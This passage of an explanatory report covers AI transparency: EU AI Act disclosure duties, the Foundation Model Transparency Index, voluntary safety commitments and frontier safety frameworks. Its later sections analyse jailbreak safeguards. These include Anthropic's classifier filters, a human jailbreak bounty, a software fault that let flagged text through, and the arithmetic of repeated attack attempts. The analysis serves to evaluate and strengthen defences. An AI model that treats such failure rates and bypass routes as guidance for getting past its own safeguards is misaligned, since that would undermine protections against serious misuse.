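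The 42 points combine BLOOM's 36 with 6 from GPT-4. Two of the six are for naming the EU countries where the model was available. *A study by Stanford University*, in the newsletter kaitchup, describes such points as easy to get, which seems right. The other four are for describing capabilities, mitigations, evaluations and testing more fully. An open release doesn't prevent fuller descriptions, but producing them takes money and specialist staff. BigScience could plausibly have reached 42 with a larger testing budget.

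OpenAI would have needed 17 more points to match the combined score, 16 of them for data, computing and energy. It already had most of this information or could have got it from Microsoft, so the difficulty was commercial and legal. Its GPT-4 report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as grounds for what it left out. BigScience, a research collaboration, had no product to protect and so lacked the motives that kept OpenAI silent on data and energy. The combined score therefore shows that somebody could make each disclosure, but not that one organisation would have reason to make them all.

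Bommasani and colleagues partly anticipated this. They said the disclosures should be commercially feasible "if foundation model providers collectively take action" through industry standards or regulation. A common rule does remove the worry that a company which publishes first will help rivals who publish nothing. But companies would still worry about lawsuits, and one with a technical lead would still reveal more than it learned. The argument is a sound case for regulation but a weak prediction of what companies would do voluntarily.

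Later evidence supports the technical half of the claim. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about the AI Act's documentation criteria. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, an open model from the Swiss AI research initiative, was designed with the Act in mind and scored 38, so one organisation can answer nearly every question if it plans to from the start. The best models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all scored 31. However, Apertus is not a commercial flagship, and the four companies' scores are for models with openly available weights, not the closed models that earn most of their money.

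### Practice and legal compliance

The law was still a draft, so providers could not yet have failed to comply with it, although the study's title used the word "comply" and some headlines announced that they had failed. Zhang told the technology newsletter Tech Brew that the scores reflected an interpretation of a draft that had no specifics on enforcement or evaluation metrics. The researchers wrote that their reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation" and that the final law might well lead to different results. Kaitchup objected that the researchers could look only at models trained before any such rule existed.

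Public information is also an imperfect guide to compliance. A company that kept complete records but would show them only to a regulator would score 0. Bommasani and colleagues therefore invited providers to respond.

The energy score shows the mismatch best. The Parliament's draft required providers to use applicable standards to reduce energy use and to build in the ability to measure and log consumption, but only once those standards existed. It didn't require them to publish a total, so a provider could have logged all its consumption and still received no points.

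The study is still useful as a record of what an outsider could learn in June 2023. The gaps in the public record were real regardless of what the law ended up requiring, and Stanford's later transparency index dropped the question of compliance and scored disclosure directly. The scores were never a good forecast of who would break the law, and the researchers warned on the project's front page that many aspects of the analysis would probably be out of date by the time the Act applied.

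### From the draft to the final Act

In December 2023, as the negotiations were ending, Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the study, published a proposed compromise. It kept public disclosure and addressed a common excuse for not reporting energy use, that the cloud company would not share the figures. In that case, the provider could disclose who ran the hardware and where, so that others could make a reasonable estimate using the amount of hardware and the training time. The proposal also called for independent auditors to have access to models.

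The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, kept much of the information the Parliament had wanted but directed most of it to different readers. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 requirements for general-purpose models, most of them disclosures to governments or to companies that build on a model. The only public disclosure required specifically for these models is a summary of the training data.

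Under *Article 53*, providers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, or to national authorities. *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", which a provider may estimate from computing resources if it has no measurement. For these models, the final Act dropped the draft's duty to reduce energy use. *Article 53* also places everything the authorities obtain, including energy figures and trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules.

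The Parliament's draft applied the same risk requirements to all providers, while the final Act reserves most of its risk requirements for models with "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3. Eight models met that threshold in August 2024, according to estimates used by Bommasani and colleagues. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. The final Act no longer lists an explanation of non-mitigated risks among the items providers must document, though a later code of practice returned to the subject.

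All providers covered by the documentation duty must record their testing process and evaluation results, but only those with systemic-risk models must give the authorities a detailed description of their evaluation strategies. The Act does the least to close the auditing gap, because it gives independent auditors no right of access to models. Maximum fines rose from 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million in the Parliament's text to 3% or €15 million, whichever is greater.

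Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from many of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. As a result, many of the open developers that disclosed the most about energy in 2023 don't have to give the regulator a figure. The closed providers that disclosed almost nothing now have to produce one, though the public has no right to see it.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission guidance reproduced in Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A month earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)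 had postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. In the first year, the AI Office relied mainly on what The EU AI Act Newsletter calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It planned to continue them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

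## Three editions of the Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index first appeared in October 2023, four months after the narrower scoring against the draft AI Act. Further editions followed in May 2024 and December 2025. No new edition had appeared in 2026 by early December.

### How the researchers score a company

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risk mitigations, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers publish the conditions for each point and, since 2025, have given companies an example answer. To earn the energy point, a company normally has to give a figure to at least one significant digit and describe how it arrived at that figure.

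In 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked each company for a report on its flagship model that answers all 100 questions and can include previously unpublished information. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. Each company then receives its scores and can contest them or disclose more. According to Wan and colleagues, companies clarified or corrected their answers to about 19 questions each at this stage in 2025, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

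Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report, compared with 14 of 19 a year earlier. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

The researchers wrote the reports for six more companies that they thought too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched by hand and with an AI agent, whose findings they checked. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8.

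These six companies averaged 25 points, and the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54. Part of the gap comes from the method, because an outsider can't find an organisation chart that a company has never published. But the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators where the method should make little difference, because they require something public, such as open weights or terms of use. They averaged 4.6 points on these, against 3.5 for the others.

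### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which the researchers give as 40 in some places and 41 in others. The table shows every company in the 2025 edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
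| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Wan and colleagues also give scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but their average matches only the scores in the table.

The indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, so the 21-point rise came from changes in what companies disclosed and from the new method. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a gain for readers, although some of the information was slight. For example, when asked about the human labour behind their training data, several companies said only that they hadn't used any.

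The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies at the same time. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points or so, about two-thirds of the fall, came from the change in companies. Five participants from 2024, including Microsoft and Stability AI, were missing in 2025. They had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

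Even the 6-point fall is partly due to method, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by less than 2 points, from about 56 to 54. Some individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining change is due to the new indicators, because the researchers did not score the 2025 companies on the old ones. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only 9 stayed the same. Several became stricter. A company no longer earns a point for a vague description of a model's capabilities, such as "text generation", and now has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Others became easier, because companies now answer questions about only their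 five largest data sources instead of all of them. Overall, the changes probably lowered scores.

In its headline announcing the results, Stanford HAI described transparency in AI as "on the decline". Companies' individual answers are better evidence of this than the averages, which support it only weakly. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it disclosed the type and total hours without the number, and it released no technical report. Mistral's flagship changed from an open model in 2024 to a closed one in 2025, when the company earned none of the 34 upstream points.

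### The 2025 results on energy, tests and risks

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Any key information on the environmental impact of training | 3 |
| Capability evaluations, published with the model | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability evaluations | 2 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Risk evaluations, published with the model | 4 |
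| Code and prompts to repeat the risk evaluations | 1 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| A list of its mitigations | 8 |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| Tests of how well the mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the mitigation tests | 0 |

Only IBM, Writer and Meta disclosed any environmental information, and Meta's covered only emissions. IBM and Writer earned all nine indicators on computing, which include energy, emissions and water. The other eleven companies averaged 12% on these indicators. DeepSeek scored highest of the eleven, at 44%, but disclosed no environmental figures.

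Almost every company published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None of the twelve companies reported train-test overlap, so customers could not tell how much memorised questions had inflated the scores.

Similarly, eight companies listed their mitigations, but only five linked them to particular risks, and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well they worked. IBM was the only company whose risk evaluation outsiders could repeat, but even IBM did not provide the means to repeat its mitigation tests. It missed five points, including one for that omission and one for train-test overlap.

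No indicator covers whether an independent auditor has checked a company's claims. The closest one is about which outside parties the company hired to evaluate risks, and AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI responded to it. IBM mentioned an audit in its answer to a question about data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that the firm Schellman had access to IBM's training data while certifying the company under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers IBM's management processes, so it doesn't confirm the energy or test figures in the report.

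### Two companies' emissions figures

Meta put the location-based emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes of CO2e. It put the market-based emissions at zero, because it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Meta did not earn the energy point, but it gave enough information for a reader to estimate the energy. Training took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a rated power of 700 watts:

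7.38 million hours × 0.7 kW = 5,166 megawatt-hours

1,999 tonnes ÷ 5,166 megawatt-hours = 387 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour

IBM used a US average of 390 grams per kilowatt-hour in the same edition, so Meta may well have used a national average too. In that case the 1,999 tonnes would not reflect the grids where the training took place. The estimate is also uncertain because Meta said it adjusted the power figure for data centre overhead. If that added 10%, the energy would be about 5,680 megawatt-hours and the carbon intensity 352 grams per kilowatt-hour. The energy could not have been estimated from the market-based figure, which would be zero however much electricity Meta had used.

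AI21 Labs gave more information in 2024 and then withdrew it. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for its Jurassic-2 model, and emissions of "2-300 tCO2eq". The implied carbon intensity depends on how one reads that range:

| Reading of the emissions range | Low ends of both ranges | High ends of both ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 300 tonnes | 3.5 g/kWh | 395 g/kWh |
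| 200 to 300 tonnes | 351 g/kWh | 395 g/kWh |

A carbon intensity of 3.5 grams is far below the 20 grams that Lacoste and colleagues gave for the cleanest grids, so 2 tonnes is not credible as a location-based figure. AI21 Labs almost certainly meant 200 to 300 tonnes. The researchers who scored the answer also read it that way, awarding the point because the first digit was either 2 or 3.

IBM's later figures support the same reading. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for Jurassic-2, and IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³ for its Granite model, along with 757 megawatt-hours of energy and 295 tonnes of emissions. AI21 Labs' estimate was therefore reasonable, and only its shorthand made the emissions range look so wide.

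AI21 Labs gave neither figure for its 2025 flagship, Jamba 1.6. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* answers the questions on energy, emissions and water with the same paragraph, which mentions the sustainability and carbon offset programmes of the company's cloud suppliers but gives no quantities. AI21 Labs also used this paragraph in 2024 to answer a question about environmental impacts other than carbon, and it earned no point then either.

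### Why companies withhold information

Companies now explain why they don't disclose information more often than they did in 2023, though some of the explanations lack detail. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons that varied by subject.

Wan and colleagues argue that commercial and legal pressures help explain why scores are low, but not why they differ so much. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how highly each company prioritises transparency. Their argument is more convincing for some of these pressures than for others.

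The weakest of the explanations is that a company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, because the cloud supplier holds the data. Of the ten companies that disclosed nothing on environmental impact, five (Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google and xAI) trained on computers they owned. On the computing questions other than who provided the computers, the established technology companies, all of which used their own, earned 18.8% of the points, while the startups, many of which rent, earned 21.4%.

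Under the 2025 rules, a company could also earn the energy point by stating what information its supplier had not provided and why. AI21 Labs did not do this. It had produced an estimate in 2024, when it rented from the same two suppliers, Amazon and Google.

IBM published its chip-hours, total computation and costs, including an estimate of $10 million for the whole model, which shows that a company can collect and publish this information. It is weaker evidence about how much publishing it would hurt OpenAI or Google competitively. IBM's model took about one-eighteenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so rivals at the frontier would learn little from IBM's figures. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most, as we would expect if they were withholding it for competitive reasons.

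Google's argument about reverse engineering is plausible for a full set of technical details but less convincing for a rounded energy total, particularly when outsiders already publish estimates of the computation. DeepSeek disclosed its chips and the length of its training run for R1, a model that competed with the leading American ones.

Writer and AI21 Labs are both startups that sell mainly to businesses and rent their computers, yet Writer earned all nine computing points and AI21 Labs earned two. Because their circumstances are so similar, competition can't explain much of this gap, which mostly reflects what each company chose to disclose.

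The leading developers differ less from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and neither earned more than 3 of the 34 upstream points. Along with Amazon, Google and Meta, they belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Incentives probably matter more for the largest providers than the overall spread of scores suggests.

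Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Companies may withhold their data sources because a list could help other copyright owners sue. This explanation fits the results well, because companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the size and make-up of their data, the lowest share for any subject. Only IBM named the sources from which it licensed data, and it may have had less to fear because it also reports removing data from websites known for pirated material. However, copyright lawsuits don't give companies a reason to hide their electricity use.

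The companies' disclosures suggest that legal and commercial advice shapes what they publish. All thirteen published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. Only four published risk evaluations when they released their models, and a claimant could use those evaluations against them. Twelve published capability scores, which carry less legal risk and attract customers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of how well their mitigations work, even though they have very large numbers of users who might sue.

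The danger of publishing test prompts about weapons may partly explain why no company made its mitigation tests repeatable. That danger does not apply to the code for an ordinary mathematics or science exam, yet ten of the twelve companies with capability scores did not publish that code.

Companies with security concerns also sometimes agree to a limited disclosure when asked. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. Some companies described their protections for the first time in 2025 because the Index team had asked.

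Customers may have more influence than any of these pressures. AI21 Labs said it disclosed more in 2024 because its business customers were asking for greater transparency. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, compared with 30 for the seven that also sell directly to consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and has staff who can read a technical report. But it may not care about electricity use. AI21 Labs dropped its energy figures in 2025 despite its customers' requests for transparency.

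### Does the Index reward paperwork?

A company can raise its score by writing better answers, without changing its practices. In 2024, AI21 Labs earned a point by stating that it did not filter harmful material from its training data. In 2025, IBM earned one partly by explaining that a contract prevented it from saying how it paid one of its data suppliers. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

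The points also don't depend on whether a figure is accurate. IBM's energy answer is one of the clearest in the Index. It multiplied 832,102 chip-hours by 700 watts and a PUE of 1.3 to get 757 megawatt-hours, then used the US average carbon intensity to get emissions of 295.2 tonnes. But IBM also stated that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, which would come to 2.2 million chip-hours. At 832,102 chip-hours, those chips would have been running for only 45 days.

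The explanation may be simple, such as gaps between training stages or other work on the same chips. If the chips sat idle between stages, the estimate leaves out the electricity they used then, an omission that was large in the case of BLOOM. IBM owns the computers and could have metered them. Its figures are also for Granite 3.0, while the Index lists Granite 3.3 as the company's flagship.

The researchers' example of a good energy answer could lead companies to understate their energy use, and a company that copied it would still earn the point. The example converts computation to energy at 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour, a rate that seems to assume chips run at their full rated speed. Applied to IBM's model, that rate gives 151 megawatt-hours, a fifth of IBM's estimate, even though IBM used newer chips than the example does. The same assumption would have understated GPT-3's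 energy use by about the same proportion.

Wan and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They concede that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, which is why they made some indicators stricter, and that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into its report. They still defend measuring disclosure separately from conduct. They say the process has led companies to publish information that was not public before, and some to set up internal procedures for gathering it.

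Bommasani and colleagues add that an index gives companies concrete targets and strengthens the position of employees who want more openness. They cite a study of a similar ranking, which scored technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Based on internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, the study concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

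The researchers also disclose their ties to the industry. The Stanford centre and institute that house the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The researchers state that these ties did not affect the results. They publish every company's answers alongside the scores, so readers can check whether an answer deserved its point.

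Checking whether the answer is true is much harder. Readers can see the mismatch in IBM's chip-hours only because IBM published the number of chips, days and total hours, whereas Anthropic's sentence about proprietary information gives them nothing to compare. Resolving the mismatch would require looking at IBM's logs, which is not part of the scoring.

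## Voluntary disclosure of risk mitigation, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, a month after the Stanford scoring, seven companies made eight promises to the White House about the safety of their models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The sixth promise was to publish a report with every significant new model. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the reports should include: safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The companies also promised to disclose their safety procedures. They did not promise to measure how well those procedures worked or to state the residual risk.

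Companies had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only where this was "responsible", which each company judged for itself. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose model matched GPT-4 but did not surpass it did not have to report. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best model.

### What the companies published

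In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses a similar method. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the promises, which never defined, for example, what a company had to do to "protect children".

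The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average is slightly inflated because eight companies earned all four points on the indicators for watermarks and similar labels on machine-made audio and images, though they made no models that produce either. Without those 32 points, the companies earned half of what was available.

The companies averaged 64% on public reporting, but they were much more open about some subjects than others. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations, and about a third reported adversarial testing for a release.

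The average score for protecting model weights was far lower. The study reports it as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the score table. Either figure is weak evidence that companies broke their promises. As Wang and colleagues point out, only one of the eight promises, public reporting, committed companies to tell the public anything, and the White House set up no way to monitor the rest.

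### From promises to frameworks

The next round of promises dealt with mitigation directly and was much more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations, including Mistral, Samsung and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists what they agreed to do. The signatories would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how mitigations would keep the risk below them, and take the mitigations' efficacy into account. They would go ahead with a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the threshold, and would not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation could achieve that.

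The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already recommended much of this in a "potential menu" of practices for leading developers, including thresholds set in advance. In the Seoul text, companies promised to follow some of these practices, with an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies again decided for themselves when the exception applied, though they agreed to share fuller information with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

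More organisations signed the commitments later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count 12 signatories that published a framework and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that IBM and Samsung published similar documents.

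### How a framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 12 frameworks by their capability thresholds, their security for model weights, their safeguards on released models and their conditions for halting a release. OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, shows how these parts are meant to fit together:

1. OpenAI sets thresholds for the capabilities it tracks. For AI that speeds up AI research, one threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
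2. Staff test the model and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group in a "Capabilities Report".
3. Staff set out the planned safeguards in a "Safeguards Report". Safeguards against misuse should resist jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse), detect harmful use and restrict access to vetted users.
4. The group assesses the residual risk and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. They can also decide without the group, and the board can reverse their decision.

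The difficult part is deciding how good the safeguards have to be. A capability threshold is of little use without a matching target for the safeguard, such as Stelling and colleagues' example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None of the 12 frameworks contained a numerical target like that, though some set targets in words. At one level of capability, for example, Anthropic's safeguards had to make it "highly unlikely" that people with realistic resources could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. A reader can't tell from this whether stopping 95% of attempts is enough, and Anthropic's own staff could reasonably disagree.

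Companies also have to keep testing a model after its release, because people find ways to get more out of it and earlier results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies made little or no commitment to any testing schedule.

### How outside raters scored the frameworks

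Stelling and colleagues wrote their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

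The scores were especially low on whether mitigations work:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score of the 12 |
|---|---|
| A target for safeguards against misuse, in words | 75% (OpenAI) |
| A measurable target for those safeguards | 10% |
| A case that thresholds and targets together keep residual risk tolerable | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Proof that the safeguards meet their target | 25% (six companies) |
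| Outside verification of the safeguards | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |
| A commitment to stop development if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) |
| A commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% |

Anthropic scored 34% on a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A company that copied the best available answer on every criterion would still score only 54%. They scored what companies had written down, regardless of whether it was wise or whether anyone followed it, so the scores don't measure how close a company was to being safe. SaferAI also has some stake in the results, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

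Raters who look at different evidence reach different rankings. SaferAI put Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%), while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI rated only the frameworks, and Meta's contained firmer promises. AI Lab Watch also considered what companies did, including their safety research. There was no settled way to grade these documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria but did not grade any company. Anthropic's first place depends less on the method, since Anthropic also came first in a broader safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute (Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, 2026).

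xAI's record shows how little a voluntary framework can bind the company that wrote it. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI published no model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

Some frameworks contained explicit escape clauses. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. The reasoning is defensible for any one company, but if every company adopts it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI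 had finished its assessment.

### One safeguard with published results

A framework sets out what a company intends to do, and the system card should show what it did for a particular model. System cards have become much longer since Mitchell and colleagues proposed one or two pages in 2018. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares system cards. But a long card can still leave out whether the mitigations work, and only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index published tests of how well theirs worked.

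Anthropic published one of the most detailed examples, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), in January 2025. It describes a pair of filters for a chatbot. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both filters are language models that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field and so could help an amateur carry out a long technical process.

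The paper's main results come from two different versions of the system:

| Measure | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused in automated tests | 14% without the filters, over 95% with them | Later version, for chemical weapons |
| Extra refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points | Later version |
| Extra computing to run the model | 23.7% | Later version |
| Human testers who got all ten forbidden answers in at least half the detail of an unprotected model | None | Early prototype |
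| Most forbidden answers any tester got in similar detail to an unprotected model | No more than 6 of 10 | Early prototype |

In the automated tests, the share of attacks the system did not refuse fell from 86% without the filters to less than 5% with them, a reduction of at least 17-fold. Reporting the rate without the filters matters because refusing over 95% of attacks would be unremarkable for a model that already refused 90%.

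For the human tests, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The paper's abstract gives a cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours", near the low end of that range.

Human experts spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused far more legitimate requests than the later version. Refusing more makes a filter easier to defend but worse to use. The later version adds few refusals, but the main evidence that it is strong is an automated test. The paper therefore doesn't show that a filter users barely notice withstood thousands of hours of expert attack.

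An increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is about one more refusal in every 263 requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct. The mistaken ones probably fell mostly on people with legitimate questions about chemistry, and an average over all traffic doesn't show how often the filter blocks a chemistry teacher.

The automated figure depends on which attacks Anthropic chose for the test. The 5% is the rate at which the system failed to refuse. Some of the answers it gave may have been useless, so the figure could overstate how often it gave real help. The figure covers chemical weapons and doesn't measure how well Anthropic protects against cyberattacks or fraud.

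One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably exclude this fault when they judge the filter. It still counts toward the residual risk of the whole product, because a real attacker could have exploited it.

In its follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic aimed to reduce both drawbacks. The system runs the more compute-intensive check only on material that a first check has flagged, and it evaluates an answer together with the conversation around it.

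### Why one efficacy figure is not enough

Suppose that a safeguard stops 95% of attempts, and that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The chance that it stops all of 20 attempts is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

| Attempts stopped | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 100 |
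|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

A safeguard would have to stop about 99.7% of attempts to keep the chance of at least one break in 20 attempts below 5%. Small differences between high scores therefore matter a lot. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent set of tests, put the chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On the same assumption, the chance of at least one break in 20 attempts would be about 25% for Astra and 69% for Neon.

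Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance may be lower or higher than 64%. If a safeguard always stops certain attacks and always misses others, repeating a failed attack gains nothing, and the chance is lower. A provider can also lower it by suspending an account after a few flagged requests, so that most people never get 20 attempts. But people learn from refusals and change their approach, which raises the chance.

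An attacker may need more than one success to do harm. Suppose they need ten separate answers and have 20 independent attempts at each. If the chance of getting each answer is 64%, the chance of getting all ten is about 1%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because an attacker who finds one can use it for all ten. This is why Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, and why their human test, which involved ten questions and weeks of effort, is more informative about serious misuse than the 95% figure.

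A provider that publishes only "95% blocked" leaves out most of what a reader needs to estimate the risk. It should also report the block rate without the safeguard, the number of attempts each tester had, the testers' skill and time, and the attack success rate after repeated attempts. It should include the rate of mistaken refusals too, because a model that refuses everything would block 100% of attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines both measures in an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

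Cost is another useful measure because it accounts for attackers who keep trying. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards reliably. Two of the four models it tested withstood the attacks, while the safeguards on the other two could be defeated for under $300 each.

### The case for withholding details

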